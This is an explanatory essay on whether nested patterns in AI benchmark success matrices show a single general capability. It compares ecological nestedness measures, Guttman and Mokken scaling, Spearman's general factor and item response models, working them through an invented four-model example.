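# Do Nested Success Patterns Show That AI Benchmarks Measure One General Capability?

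## Success matrices, nested patterns and the idea of one general ability

In AI testing, nestedness is the degree to which the tasks that weaker models solve are subsets of the tasks that stronger models solve. Researchers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. The record of which tasks each model solved often looks nested. Models near the bottom of the ranking mostly solve tasks that nearly every model solves, and models higher up solve those and some harder ones. It is easy to infer from this pattern that the benchmark measures one general capability, which some models have more of than others, and then that publishing one number per model is enough.

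A success matrix is a table with models as rows and tasks as columns, with a 1 where the model solves the task and a 0 where it fails. Some tasks yield a graded score, such as a percentage of correct answers, so someone has to choose a pass mark to convert each score to a 1 or 0. The invented example below has four models and four tasks, and the last model, D, comes in two versions.

| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Total |
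|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| D (ladder version) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D (specialist version) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the first D, each model solves everything the model below it solves, plus one more task, so anyone who knows a model's total can fill in its whole row. With the second D, the other three rows stay the same, but D solves only task 4, which B and C both fail. D still totals 1 and ranks last, so a leaderboard that shows only totals looks the same in both cases. Someone who needed task 4 done would prefer D to B and C, but could not learn that from the leaderboard.

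After the change, the tasks the weaker model solves are still a subset of those the stronger model solves in four of the six pairs of models. The exceptions are D and B, and D and C. In a matrix with a hundred models, one row like D's would barely change an overall measure of nestedness.

### Islands, pollinators and questionnaires

The idea of nestedness comes from the study of where species live. Places with few species tend to hold a subset of the species found in richer places. *A consumer's guide to nestedness analysis* (Ulrich, Almeida-Neto and Gotelli, 2009) credits Hultén (1937), Darlington (1957) and Daubenmire (1975) with proposing the idea independently. Darlington suggested that animals spreading over water from a mainland reach the nearest island first and then the next nearest, with some species failing to make each crossing. The farthest island ends up with only the best travellers,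 all of which also live on the nearer islands.

The ecologists Patterson and Atmar introduced the precise concept of nestedness and the first way of measuring it in 1986, according to Mariani, Ren and colleagues (2019) in *Nestedness in complex networks*. Patterson and Atmar thought that the pattern came more from extinction than from arrival, with species vanishing from islands and habitat fragments in a fairly regular order. In 2003 ecologists applied the idea to species that depend on one another. They examined 25 networks of plants and pollinators and 27 of plants and fruit-eating animals, and most were nested. In a nested pollinator network, a pollinator that visits few plants tends to visit plants that the busier pollinators also visit. Mariani and colleagues give a definition that covers all these cases: if one member of a class has fewer partners than another member of the same class,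 then the other member shares all of those partners. In a success matrix, the members are models and their partners are the tasks they solve.

Ecologists call a species with many partners a generalist and a species with few a specialist. In AI, a generalist is a model that solves many of the tasks in the matrix, and a specialist is one that solves few. In everyday English a specialist has some skill that others lack, but the ecological term refers only to the number of partners, or here, tasks solved. Model D is a specialist in both versions of the example, but only the second version gives it a skill that the other models lack.

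Ecologists have also debated for decades what a nested pattern proves. Ulrich and colleagues list several mechanisms that can produce nesting among islands. Species may differ in how well they travel, how easily they die out or how much hardship they tolerate. Chance can also produce nesting. If common species are more likely to land anywhere, and large islands collect more arrivals, then small islands will mostly hold common species that the large islands also hold. Ulrich and colleagues conclude that in most cases the pattern alone cannot separate these mechanisms, and ecologists need other data, such as the order in which species went extinct.

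Social scientists found the same pattern in questionnaires. In 1944 Louis Guttman proposed the scalogram, a chart of survey answers. In passages reprinted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal*, he describes it as having a row for each type of person and a column for each category of answer, and the analysis looks for an order in both. In a standard illustration, respondents say whether they would accept immigrants as residents of the country, of the town and of the neighbourhood, then as next-door neighbours, and finally as a child's spouse. People who say yes to a later question have usually said yes to all the earlier ones. If everyone answers this way, a respondent with two yeses must have accepted the first two items and refused the other three.

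Such a set of answers is a perfect Guttman scale. The ladder is one too, because it is a perfectly nested success matrix, in which each row can be recovered from its total. *Biogeography*, a note on a statistical model of species on islands, also connects the two literatures. It quotes the observation that the model explains all of the variance only if the species occurrences fit a perfect Guttman ordering. Perfect scales are rare in practice. The encyclopedia entry *Guttman Scale* says they work well for concrete or naturally ranked matters, such as smoking or social distance, but are harder to build for abstract attitudes. They also depend on who answers. In the example, swapping one D for the other destroys the scale even though the tasks stay the same.

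### Correlated tests and the general factor

Nestedness concerns individual tasks. An older line of research studies how scores on whole tests are related, usually by measuring their correlation, a number from −1 to 1. The correlation is close to 1 when people who do well on one test also do well on the other, near 0 when scores on one test don't help predict scores on the other, and negative when people who do well on one tend to do badly on the other.

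In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys at a preparatory school on six measures: their results in classics, French, English and mathematics, their ability to tell nearly identical tones apart, and their musical talent. All fifteen correlations between pairs of measures were positive. The highest was 0.83, between classics and French, and the lowest was 0.40, between telling tones apart and musical talent. Psychologists call this pattern of all-positive correlations the positive manifold, and they have found it repeatedly in other populations and with other tests.

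When many tests correlate, a statistician can compress them. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the test scores that captures as much of the variation between test-takers as any single weighted sum can. The first-component share is the proportion of the total variance that it captures. For K tests in which every pair has the same correlation r, the share is

(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

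A single statistical dimension can account for at most one sixth (about 17%) of the variance in six unrelated tests (r = 0) and for all of it in six tests that agree perfectly (r = 1). Spearman's fifteen correlations average 0.61, which gives a share of about 68%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) puts the usual range for human test batteries at 40 to 60%. A single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among different tests is called a general factor, or *g*.

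A general factor is compatible with exceptions. Spearman mentions that the best musician in the school stood far from high intellectually, and answers that a correlation only measures a tendency and does not exclude such cases. A narrower comparison also showed separate abilities. The ability shared by two Latin exercises overlapped by only 74% with the ability shared by two French exercises, which left 26% specific to each language. A positive manifold is therefore a looser pattern than a Guttman scale, and it allows for the D that solves only task 4.

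Finding a common factor does not settle what it *is*. Spearman wrote of a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)", allowing that it might be several things. Krakauer separates two claims that tend to be confused because both use the letter *g*. Psychometric *g* is a regularity in the scores that anyone can compute. Psychological *g* is a theory that a capacity inside the test-taker causes the scores to correlate. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* draws the same distinction, calling a factor "reflective" if it causes test performance and "formative" if it is a consequence of it. A price index is formative in this sense, because it summarises the prices of things like bread and rent but does not cause them.

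Psychologists have at least three explanations of the positive manifold, and only the first needs a single cause:

- **One ability.** People differ in some general capacity, and every test draws on it.
- **Sampling.** The mind consists of a great many small processes. Each test uses some of them, any two tests share a few, and the shared ones make the scores correlate. Godfrey Thomson proposed this in 1916.
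- **Mutualism.** Abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* offers direct evidence for the last of these. The study followed 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those who began with better vocabulary or reasoning gained more in the other ability. A mutualism model described the changes better than a *g*-factor model. The study covers only one pair of abilities over one interval, so it is stronger evidence that correlations can grow without a common cause than that no common cause exists.

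*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reports several objections to the sampling explanation from Jensen and Eysenck, including that some very narrow tests are strongly related to *g*, although a narrow test should draw on few processes. The same article criticizes the single-ability account because a century of research has produced no consensus on where *g* comes from, and it allows that all three explanations may be partly right. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* judges that most researchers accept *g* as a description but still argue about its meaning.

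### Two questions about AI benchmarks

Does a nested success matrix show that a benchmark measures one ability? And if it did, would one reported score per model be enough?

One argument for a single general ability is that it would explain nested success patterns. If every model has a level of capability, every task requires some level, and a model solves exactly the tasks whose required level it meets, then the success matrix is always perfectly nested. Some findings about language models fit this picture. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.64 between language models' scores on different subtasks. All the correlations were positive, and the weakest was 0.11.

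Models also seem to learn tasks in a similar order during training. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) recorded when each model first reached 80% on each of a set of tasks, and compared the resulting orders. They agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.88 between Amber and the OLMo-2 models, which belong to different model families. If all models learned tasks in the same order and never lost any, the sets of tasks passed by snapshots taken during their training would be nested. But some of the tasks combined two simpler ones, and in 19 cases a model mastered the combination before one of its parts, and in 3 cases before both. The agreement also depended on the pass mark, dropping substantially when the researchers replaced the fixed 80% with a mark relative to each model's own best performance. They suspect the relative mark is at fault, since a weak model can reach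 it without being good at the task.

The ecologists' doubt also applies to the first question. One ability would produce nesting, but other causes might too. Krakauer names several that are specific to AI. Developers build each model to improve on the last, so early models are bad at everything and late models are good at everything, even if the skills are unrelated. Models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. Laboratories know the benchmarks and optimise for them.

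Spearman faced the first problem when he studied children, because older children differ from younger ones in many ways at once. In one small group, the correlation between sharper senses and intelligence was −0.39 before correcting for age and +0.41 after. The group was too small for either figure to be strong evidence, but the difference shows how much a third variable can change a correlation. For AI models, the obvious third variable is the release date.

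Some models also have uneven profiles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested reasoning models on several families of puzzles and found that DeepSeek V3.2 did well on Rubik's Cube but often collapsed on puzzles with many constraints. It concludes that reasoning ability in these models depends on the structure of the task and is not uniformly general. An uneven profile can still fit a nested pattern, since stronger models may solve the same Rubik's Cube problems, but it breaks the pattern if a model that ranks higher overall fails Rubik's Cube problems that DeepSeek V3.2 solves.

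A Guttman scale is the best case for reporting a single score. In the ladder, a model's total is enough to work out which of the four columns it passed, so printing them as well would add nothing. Real matrices never fit this pattern perfectly, but if one ability accounts for nearly all the results, a reader might reasonably accept losing a little information in return for a number that makes any two models easy to compare.

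The size of the loss depends on what the reader wants to know. If task 4 were writing a working cyberattack, D's total of 1 would make it look like the least worrying model in the table, whether or not it could write one. A strong general factor does not rule out this error, because it describes the whole set of models and tasks, and the exception may be on the one task that matters.

Spearman firmly believed in a general ability, but he did not think that measuring it would be enough to decide who should command troops or administer a province. He planned to work out how much general intelligence mattered for a given post relative to the other requirements, including specific abilities, force of will, honesty and zeal.

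## How nestedness is measured

Almost no real success matrix is perfectly nested, so researchers need to measure how far a matrix departs from perfect nestedness. Ecologists and psychologists have each proposed several measures. The table below applies five of them to the invented example of four models and four tasks. Model D solves only task 1 in the ladder version of the example and only task 4 in the specialist version.

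| Measure | What it looks at | Ladder | Specialist version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NODF | Overlap between pairs of rows and pairs of columns | 100 | 58.3 |
| Discrepancy | 1s that would have to move to give perfect nesting | 0 | 1 |
| Spectral radius | Largest eigenvalue of the matrix, treated as a network | 2.88 | 2.82 |
| Coefficient of reproducibility | Cells that the totals predict correctly | 1 | 0.875 |
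| Loevinger's H | Order violations compared with chance | 1 | 0.2 |

The measures differ widely on how much D's odd success matters. It lowers the spectral radius by 2% and Loevinger's H by 80%.

### Temperature

According to Ulrich and colleagues, the most popular measure among ecologists is the nestedness temperature, which the table omits because it suits larger matrices. Atmar and Patterson (1993) proposed it in *The measure of order and disorder in the distribution of species* to replace their own 1986 count, which gave every missing species the same weight and depended on the size of the matrix. The name comes from a thought experiment in which an island shrinks, its species die out one by one, and the process is rerun many times. In a cold system the species die out in the same order every time, and the hotter the system, the more chance disturbs that order.

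The calculation has four steps, given here with models in place of islands and tasks in place of species:

1. **Reorder the matrix.** Move the rows and columns until the 1s crowd into the upper left corner, with strong models at the top and easy tasks on the left. The best order is the one that gives the lowest temperature. It can differ from the order of the totals, and Atmar and Patterson note that such reversals are common in disordered matrices.
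2. **Draw the line of perfect order.** This curve runs from the bottom left corner to the top right. It marks where the 1s would end and the 0s begin if the matrix had the same shape and the same fill (the share of cells that hold a 1) but were perfectly nested. In a half-full matrix it is a straight diagonal. In an emptier matrix it bends towards the upper left, and in a fuller one it bulges the other way.
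3. **Measure the unexpected cells.** A cell is unexpected if it holds a 0 on the full side of the line or a 1 on the empty side. Draw a second line through the cell, parallel to the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Call its full length inside the matrix L, and call the distance along it from the cell to the line of perfect order d. The cell's unexpectedness is u = (d / L)². Squaring gives distant exceptions more weight.
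4. **Average and rescale.** Add up u for all the unexpected cells and divide by the number of cells in the matrix to get U. The temperature is T = 100 × U / 0.04145.

Atmar and Patterson give 0.04145 as the approximate value of U in a matrix of maximum unexpectedness. U is nearly the same in a large matrix where a coin toss decides each cell. Half of the cells are then unexpected, and their relative distances d / L are spread evenly between 0 and 1/2, so the average square is 1/12. U is half of that, 1/24, or about 0.0417.

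A single exception hardly changes the temperature of a large matrix. In a perfect ladder of 100 models and 100 tasks, the weakest model solves only the easiest task. If it solves only the hardest task instead, the new 1 sits in the bottom right corner. Its distance from the line is about half the length of the longest diagonal, so its unexpectedness is about 0.25. The missing 1 would have been almost on the line, so its absence adds almost nothing. Dividing 0.25 by the 10,000 cells and rescaling gives a temperature of about 0.06.

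Atmar and Patterson address this by computing a separate temperature for each row and column, averaging the unexpectedness over that row or column alone. In the example, the weakest model's row and the hardest task's column each have a temperature of about 6, a hundred times that of the whole matrix. If random noise were the only source of disorder, all the columns would have roughly the same temperature. Atmar and Patterson therefore suspect that a species has a history of its own if its column's temperature equals or exceeds that of the whole matrix, and they call such a species idiosyncratic.

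Atmar and Patterson examine the land birds of the Queen Charlotte Islands off British Columbia. The matrix has a temperature of 15.87, and six species have temperatures near or above that, including the bald eagle and the rufous hummingbird. Other ecologists had proposed that stronger competitors drove generalist birds off the larger islands. Atmar and Patterson doubt that competition explains the eagle or the hummingbird.

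In a success matrix, a row could be hot because the model has a narrow skill that stronger models lack. A column could be hot because the task needs an unusual skill, because its answer key is wrong, or because some models saw its solution in training. Atmar and Patterson warn that researchers cannot identify the cause from the matrix without outside information, and that row and column temperatures are not independent, since one odd column raises the temperature of the rows it crosses. Unexpected failures count as much as unexpected successes, so a strong model that refuses an easy task can have as hot a row as a weak model that solves a hard one.

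Which cells count as unexpected also depends on the measure. Ulrich and colleagues mark them in a small matrix with 35 presences. The temperature method finds four unexpected absences and six unexpected presences, whereas two older counting rules find six and eleven. An evaluator looking for odd successes to investigate would get a different list from each method.

### Why temperatures are hard to compare

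Random matrices score below the 100 that the scale implies for them, because reordering finds some order in any random matrix. Atmar and Patterson acknowledge this effect. In their data, small mammals on 28 "islands" of mountain habitat in the Rocky Mountains gave a temperature of 3.81, and two randomly filled matrices of the same size and fill gave 18.96 and 37.21. Almeida-Neto, Guimarães and colleagues conclude in *A consistent metric for nestedness analysis in ecological systems* (2008) that temperature does not measure disorder. Their half-full random matrices averaged about 48, while a checkerboard, which has a strict pattern but no nesting, reached about 90. Benchmark results with a temperature of 40 could therefore be close to random.

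Temperature also depends on fill. Almeida-Neto and colleagues generated 1,000 random matrices with 30 rows and 30 columns and fills from 5% to 95%. A simple curve based on fill alone explained 95.7% of the variation in temperature, and matrices with medium fill had the highest temperatures. A benchmark that most models have nearly mastered would therefore look more nested than a half-solved one, even if the successes in both were random.

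Temperature also varies with the size of the matrix. Ulrich and colleagues report that it rises with size, but Payrató‐Borràs, Hernández and Moreno (2020), in *Measuring nestedness*, found that larger real networks tended to have lower temperatures. Real networks differ in more than size, so no simple correction for size will make two temperatures comparable.

The first two steps of the calculation are also ambiguous. According to Mariani and colleagues, the ecologists Rodríguez-Gironés and Santamaría criticized the original computer program because more than one curve satisfies its rule for the line of perfect order, and because its reordering does not reach the lowest possible temperature. Their replacement, BINMATNEST, fixes the curve with a formula and searches for a better order with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the best candidates found so far. It finds orders with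 substantially lower temperatures than the original program does. Researchers can therefore report different temperatures for the same matrix, so they should at least name the program they used.

Ulrich and colleagues also question the weighting by distance, which comes from a theory about islands. They see no prior reason to apply it to other networks. In a success matrix, the weighting makes sense if the tasks have one common order of difficulty, because a weak model's success is then more surprising on harder tasks. But the measurement is partly meant to establish whether the tasks have such an order.

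### NODF

Almeida-Neto and colleagues proposed NODF ("nestedness metric based on overlap and decreasing fill") to follow the definition of nestedness more directly. For each pair of models, NODF takes the percentage of the weaker model's solved tasks that the stronger model also solves. For each pair of tasks, it takes the percentage of models solving the harder task that also solve the easier one. A pair with equal totals scores 0. The overall score is the average over all pairs of models and all pairs of tasks.

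Every pair in the ladder has unequal totals and complete overlap, so the ladder scores 100. In the specialist version, three models solve task 1, three solve task 2, two solve task 3 and two solve task 4. The pairs score as follows:

| Models | Score | Tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 100 | 1 and 2 | 0 (tie) |
| A and C | 100 | 1 and 3 | 100 |
| A and D | 100 | 1 and 4 | 50 |
| B and C | 100 | 2 and 3 | 100 |
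| B and D | 0 | 2 and 4 | 50 |
| C and D | 0 | 3 and 4 | 0 (tie) |
| Average | 66.7 | Average | 50 |

The twelve scores add up to 700, which gives an overall NODF of 58.3. The two ties account for a good part of the shortfall from 100. Exactly the same models solve tasks 1 and 2, but the pair scores 0 because the tasks are tied. Mariani and colleagues describe a variant without the tie rule, called stable NODF. It gives tasks 1 and 2 a score of 100 and tasks 3 and 4 a score of 50, which raises the overall figure to 70.8.

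Mariani and colleagues prefer the variant because small changes in the data can change NODF sharply. Suppose one model solves 24 tasks, another solves 25, and they have 18 in common. The pair scores 75. If the weaker model solves one more task on a rerun, and it is a task the stronger model fails, the totals are equal and the score falls to 0. In the stable variant, it falls only to 72. Language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, so near-ties of this kind are likely in AI data.

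Almeida-Neto and colleagues defend the tie rule by arguing that a row cannot be nested in another row of the same size. They test it on a matrix with 15 rows and 6 columns in which only the first row and the first column are full. If rows are models and columns are tasks, one model solves every task and the other fourteen solve only the same easy one. This is a perfect Guttman scale with a temperature close to 0, but its NODF is 16. They consider the low score an advantage because a matrix with so many identical rows contains very little information about order. However, the score would mislead someone who wants to know whether reporting totals is enough.

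The shape of AI data makes the problem worse. A matrix of 20 models and 1,000 tasks has 190 pairs of models and 499,500 pairs of tasks, so the overall NODF depends almost entirely on the task pairs. If all 20 models solve the same half of the tasks, about a quarter of the task pairs are ties, and even a perfect Guttman scale would score no more than about 75. It is better to report the rows and columns separately, as NODF allows, and to focus on the rows, which compare models.

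The row score has a different weakness, which is that it can be high without any real nesting. If every model solves a random 90% of the tasks, a stronger model will solve about 90% of whatever a weaker model solves, so the untied rows will score about 90. Almeida-Neto and colleagues found that NODF depended on fill in their random matrices and peaked when fill was around 90%. They regard this as a consequence of the concept of nestedness, not a fault. A raw NODF therefore means little without a baseline from randomised matrices. However, NODF did not depend on the size or shape of the random matrices, and it was exactly 0 for a checkerboard and three other patterns with no nesting.

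A single exception also has little effect on NODF, though it has even less on temperature. In the ladder of 100 models whose weakest model solves only the hardest task, 98 of the 4,950 pairs of models score 0, and the row score is still 98 out of 100.

### Discrepancy and spectral radius

The mathematicians Brualdi and Sanderson proposed a simpler count, the discrepancy. To find it, researchers sort the rows and columns by their totals, push the 1s in each row as far left as they will go, and count how many had to move into a cell that held a 0. In the specialist version, only D's 1 has to move, from task 4 to task 1, so the discrepancy is 1. Larger and fuller matrices have more 1s to move, so researchers often divide by the total number of 1s, which here gives 1/10.

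Ties also affect the discrepancy. Tasks 3 and 4 have two solvers each, so either can come first. If task 4 comes first, B's success on task 3 also counts as out of place and the discrepancy doubles to 2. Payrató‐Borràs and colleagues suggest averaging over all the equivalent orders but find this too demanding to compute. The discrepancy also gives every misplaced 1 the same weight, however far it has to move. In an AI evaluation, a weak model's success on a dangerous task near the top of the difficulty range therefore counts no more than a success one place out of order in the middle.

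The spectral radius measures nestedness without ordering the models or tasks. It treats the success matrix as a network with one node for each model and each task, and a link wherever a model solves a task. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the network's adjacency matrix, which records these links, and it grows as well-connected nodes link to one another. Mariani and colleagues cite a theorem that motivates its use: among all connected networks with a given number of models, tasks and successes, the one with the largest spectral radius is perfectly nested.

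But a perfectly nested matrix need not have the largest spectral radius. The ladder has a spectral radius of 2.88, while another perfectly nested matrix with ten successes, in which two models solve everything and two solve only task 1, has 2.93. The specialist version, which breaks the nested pattern, has 2.82, so the ladder differs from it only slightly more than from the other nested matrix. In a large success matrix, a single specialist would barely change the spectral radius.

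### The 2020 comparison

Payrató‐Borràs and colleagues applied six measures of nestedness and two variants to 199 real networks: 191 from ecology and eight that recorded trade between buyers and sellers at two fish markets. The order of the networks from most to least nested depended strongly on the measure, and the study did not rank the measures themselves. Whether one benchmark counts as more nested than another could therefore depend on the measure used.

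They compared how much each measure depended on features that should not matter. A little-used index based on robustness was by far the least dependent. Applied to a success matrix, it removes the models one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and tracks what share of the tasks the remaining models can still solve. Then it repeats the process from weakest to strongest. The more nested the matrix, the larger the gap between the two results. Removing A from the ladder leaves no model that can solve task 4, but in the specialist version D can still solve it.

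The robustness index did not correlate significantly with a matrix's size, density, shape or number of tied totals, but it loses sensitivity as the matrix fills up. That rarely matters in ecology, where most networks are sparse, but it would matter for benchmarks on which most models solve most tasks.

NODF, stable NODF, discrepancy and a rescaled spectral radius behaved similarly, all giving higher nestedness to denser networks. Temperature fared worst in the discussion by Payrató‐Borràs and colleagues, who advise ecologists to use it with care, if at all. They also tested significance by comparing every network with randomised versions of itself, which is relevant to how much nestedness the row and column totals alone can produce.

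### The coefficient of reproducibility

Psychologists and sociologists wanted to know whether a set of questions formed a Guttman scale. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility measures how well the totals alone reproduce the answers:

reproducibility = 1 − errors / number of cells.

With the tasks ordered from easiest to hardest, a model that solved k tasks is predicted to have solved the first k, and each cell that differs from this prediction is an error. In the specialist version, the prediction matches the rows of A, B and C exactly. D is predicted to have solved only task 1, but it failed task 1 and solved task 4, which makes two errors in 16 cells. The coefficient is therefore 1 − 2/16 = 0.875, just below the customary minimum of 0.90 for a scale.

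The result depends on how ties are ordered and how errors are counted. Tasks 3 and 4 are tied, and if task 4 comes first, the prediction for B is also wrong in two cells and the coefficient falls to 0.75. Researchers usually choose the order with the fewest errors. To count errors, some researchers match each row with the perfect pattern that needs the fewest changes, whatever the row's total. D is only one change away from the pattern for a model that solves nothing, so this method gives one error and a coefficient of 0.94, which passes.

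A more serious fault for AI evaluation is that very easy benchmarks pass even if their failures are scattered at random. Suppose that 95% of the cells hold a 1. Each 0 can cause at most two errors, one where the model failed but was predicted to succeed and one where it succeeded but was predicted to fail. Errors therefore cover at most 10% of the cells, so the coefficient is at least 0.90. The same holds for a very hard benchmark on which 5% of the cells hold a 1. Still, the coefficient is easy to interpret as the share of the success matrix that a reader could reconstruct from a leaderboard and a list of tasks in order of difficulty.

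### Loevinger's H

In the late 1940s, the American psychologist Jane Loevinger proposed a coefficient, H, that corrects for this. It is based on order violations, which occur when a model solves the harder of two tasks and fails the easier one. If the two tasks were unrelated, the expected number of violations would be the number of models, times the share that solve the harder task, times the share that fail the easier one. H is one minus the ratio of observed to expected violations, each totaled over all pairs of tasks. It equals 1 for a perfect Guttman scale and is around 0 for unrelated tasks.

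In the specialist version, all the violations involve D's success on task 4:

| Tasks | Observed violations | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.75 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 4 × 2/4 × 1/4 = 0.5 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | 4 × 2/4 × 1/4 = 0.5 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 4 × 2/4 × 1/4 = 0.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 4 × 2/4 × 1/4 = 0.5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 4 × 2/4 × 2/4 = 1 |
| Total | 3 | 3.75 |

H is 1 − 3/3.75 = 0.2. The tie between tasks 3 and 4 does not affect this value. The tasks are equally hard, so either could count as the harder one. If it is task 4, D commits a violation by solving task 4 and failing task 3. If it is task 3, B commits one by solving task 3 and failing task 4. The count is 1 in either case, because two tasks with the same number of solvers always give the same count in both orders.

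In 1971 the political scientist Robert Mokken developed a method of building scales based on H and set the thresholds that researchers still use. Items with an H below 0.3 do not form a scale. A scale is weak from 0.3 to 0.4, medium from 0.4 to 0.5, and strong from 0.5 up. The specialist version has an H of 0.2, which is below the minimum. It misses by more than it does on the coefficient of reproducibility, because H excludes agreement that the difficulty of the tasks would produce by chance.

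H can also flag single tasks, as column temperatures do. The three pairs that include task 4 have 3 observed violations against 2 expected, which gives that task a coefficient of −0.5. The other three tasks have coefficients between 0.4 and 0.5. Someone building a questionnaire would drop task 4, and the remaining three tasks would form a perfect scale with an H of 1. In AI evaluation, this could be harmful if task 4 is the cyberattack, because the cleaner scale would leave out the one result that the total score doesn't predict. Researchers who apply these coefficients to AI benchmarks have to decide whether a low value means a faulty task or a separate ability.

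The choice of models also affects H. If we add two models to the specialist version, one that solves all four tasks and one that solves none, the observed total stays at 3 because neither commits a violation, but the expected total rises to 6.83. H rises from 0.2 to 0.56, which is a strong scale by Mokken's thresholds, and the coefficient of reproducibility rises to 0.92, above the customary minimum. A developer could raise H in the same way by testing a few very old and very new models alongside the ones of interest, even though B and C would still fail the task that D solves.

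## What a nested pattern implies about the number of abilities

A perfectly nested success matrix puts the models in a single order, but that order isn't necessarily a scale of one ability, because models with several separate skills can also produce perfect nesting. A matrix can have many exceptions to nesting even when the models differ in only one ability.

### Two skills behind one ladder

In the invented example of four models and four tasks, suppose that tasks 1, 2 and 3 require programming skill at levels 1, 2 and 3 respectively, and that task 4 requires chemistry skill at level 4. A model solves a task if it has at least the required level of that skill.

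| Model | Programming | Chemistry | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1, 2 |
| D (ladder version) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (specialist version) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The first four rows reproduce the ladder exactly, although the tasks need two unrelated skills. These rows are perfectly nested because both skills rise together from D to A. Replacing D with a model that knows chemistry but cannot program breaks the nesting, so nesting depends partly on which models are tested.

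The argument works for any number of skills. If each model has at least as much of every skill as the model below it, it meets every requirement that the lower model meets, even on tasks that need several skills at once. A perfectly nested matrix with a hundred tasks could therefore reflect a hundred separate skills.

For a nested pattern, the models must rank in the same order on every skill, which is stricter than a strong correlation. If two skills follow a joint normal distribution across models with a correlation of 0.9, about 14% of pairs of models still rank in opposite orders on the two skills.

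Whether such a pair breaks the nesting depends on the tasks. Suppose B's chemistry falls to 2 and C's rises to 3. Neither model is now better at both skills, but the matrix stays the same because both still fail task 4, the only chemistry task. If someone added a level 3 chemistry task, C would solve it and B would fail it. A benchmark can look nested just because it has too few tasks at the levels where the models differ.

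In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that the relationship between two skills reversed depending on which models they included. The skills were competition mathematics, tested by MATH, and reasoning about short stories, tested by MuSR. Among 188 mostly well-known models, those that scored higher on one benchmark tended to score lower on the other (rank correlation −0.64). Among all 4,576 models on the same leaderboard, the two scores tended to rise together (about +0.5). Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, since the full leaderboard covers a wider range of sizes and larger models tend to be better at both skills.

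Sha and Zhao also point out that two tasks with highly correlated results may test the same capability, or different capabilities that happen to vary together in current models. More statistics from the same matrix will not distinguish between these possibilities. A model that had one skill without the other would show that they are separate, and a developer might build one by leaving chemistry out of the training data. Until such a model appears, a single score predicts both skills equally well whether or not they are separate, but the score alone would not show that a new model lacked one of them.

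### One ability with many exceptions

The reverse problem arises because success is partly a matter of chance. The Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty b, and sets the log-odds of success equal to θ − b. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so

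P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ)).

A model has a 50% chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability, a 73% chance on a task one unit easier, and a 95% chance on a task three units easier. Although the formula gives each model only one ability, a model will sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easy one.

How often this happens follows directly from the formula. Take two tasks whose difficulties differ by d, and assume that, for a model of given ability, the result on one does not affect the result on the other. The odds of solving a task are e^(θ − b). The chance of solving only the harder task, divided by the chance of solving only the easier one, equals the ratio of the two odds, which is e^(−d). So when a model solves exactly one of the two tasks, the probability that it is the harder one is

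1 / (1 + e^d).

| Difficulty gap d | Probability that the solved task is the harder one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 3 | 5% |

The ability θ cancels out, so the table applies to both weak and strong models. Ability does affect how often a model solves exactly one of the two tasks. If the tasks are one unit apart in difficulty and the model's ability is halfway between them, it solves exactly one on 53% of attempts and only the harder one on 14% of all attempts.

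A benchmark whose tasks are close together in difficulty will therefore have many exceptions to the nested pattern, even if it measures one ability perfectly. If all the tasks are equally hard and the models' abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, Loevinger's H is about 0.17, well below Mokken's minimum of 0.3 for a scale. If all the models also had the same ability, H would be around 0.

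Reruns help to separate chance from a special skill. Suppose an AI model solves exactly one of two tasks on each of five independent reruns, and it is always the harder one. If the tasks differ in difficulty by one unit, the Rasch model gives a probability of 0.27 that the one solved is the harder task on any given rerun, and about 1 in 700 that it is the harder task on all five. A researcher who had chosen the pair in advance would have good reason to suspect a separate skill. The result would be much weaker evidence if the researcher had found the pair by searching through thousands of others.

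The two-parameter model also has one ability, but it gives each task a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The log-odds become a(θ − b). If a is positive, a model with higher ability still has a higher chance of success on every task, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. But the tasks no longer have a single order of difficulty. The table compares task X, with a = 0.5 and b = 0, and task Y, with a = 2 and b = 1.

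| Model's ability | Chance on task X | Chance on task Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12% |
| 1.33 | 66% | 66% |
| 3 | 82% | 98% |

Task Y is harder than task X for weak models but easier for strong ones. This cannot happen under the Rasch model, which gives every task the same discrimination, so the tasks have the same difficulty order for every model and the models rank the same way on every task. The two-parameter model lets discrimination vary and guarantees only the ranking of models. A strong model that solves Y and fails X is therefore consistent with the two-parameter model, although a researcher who ranked the tasks by how many models solved them might count that result as an exception.

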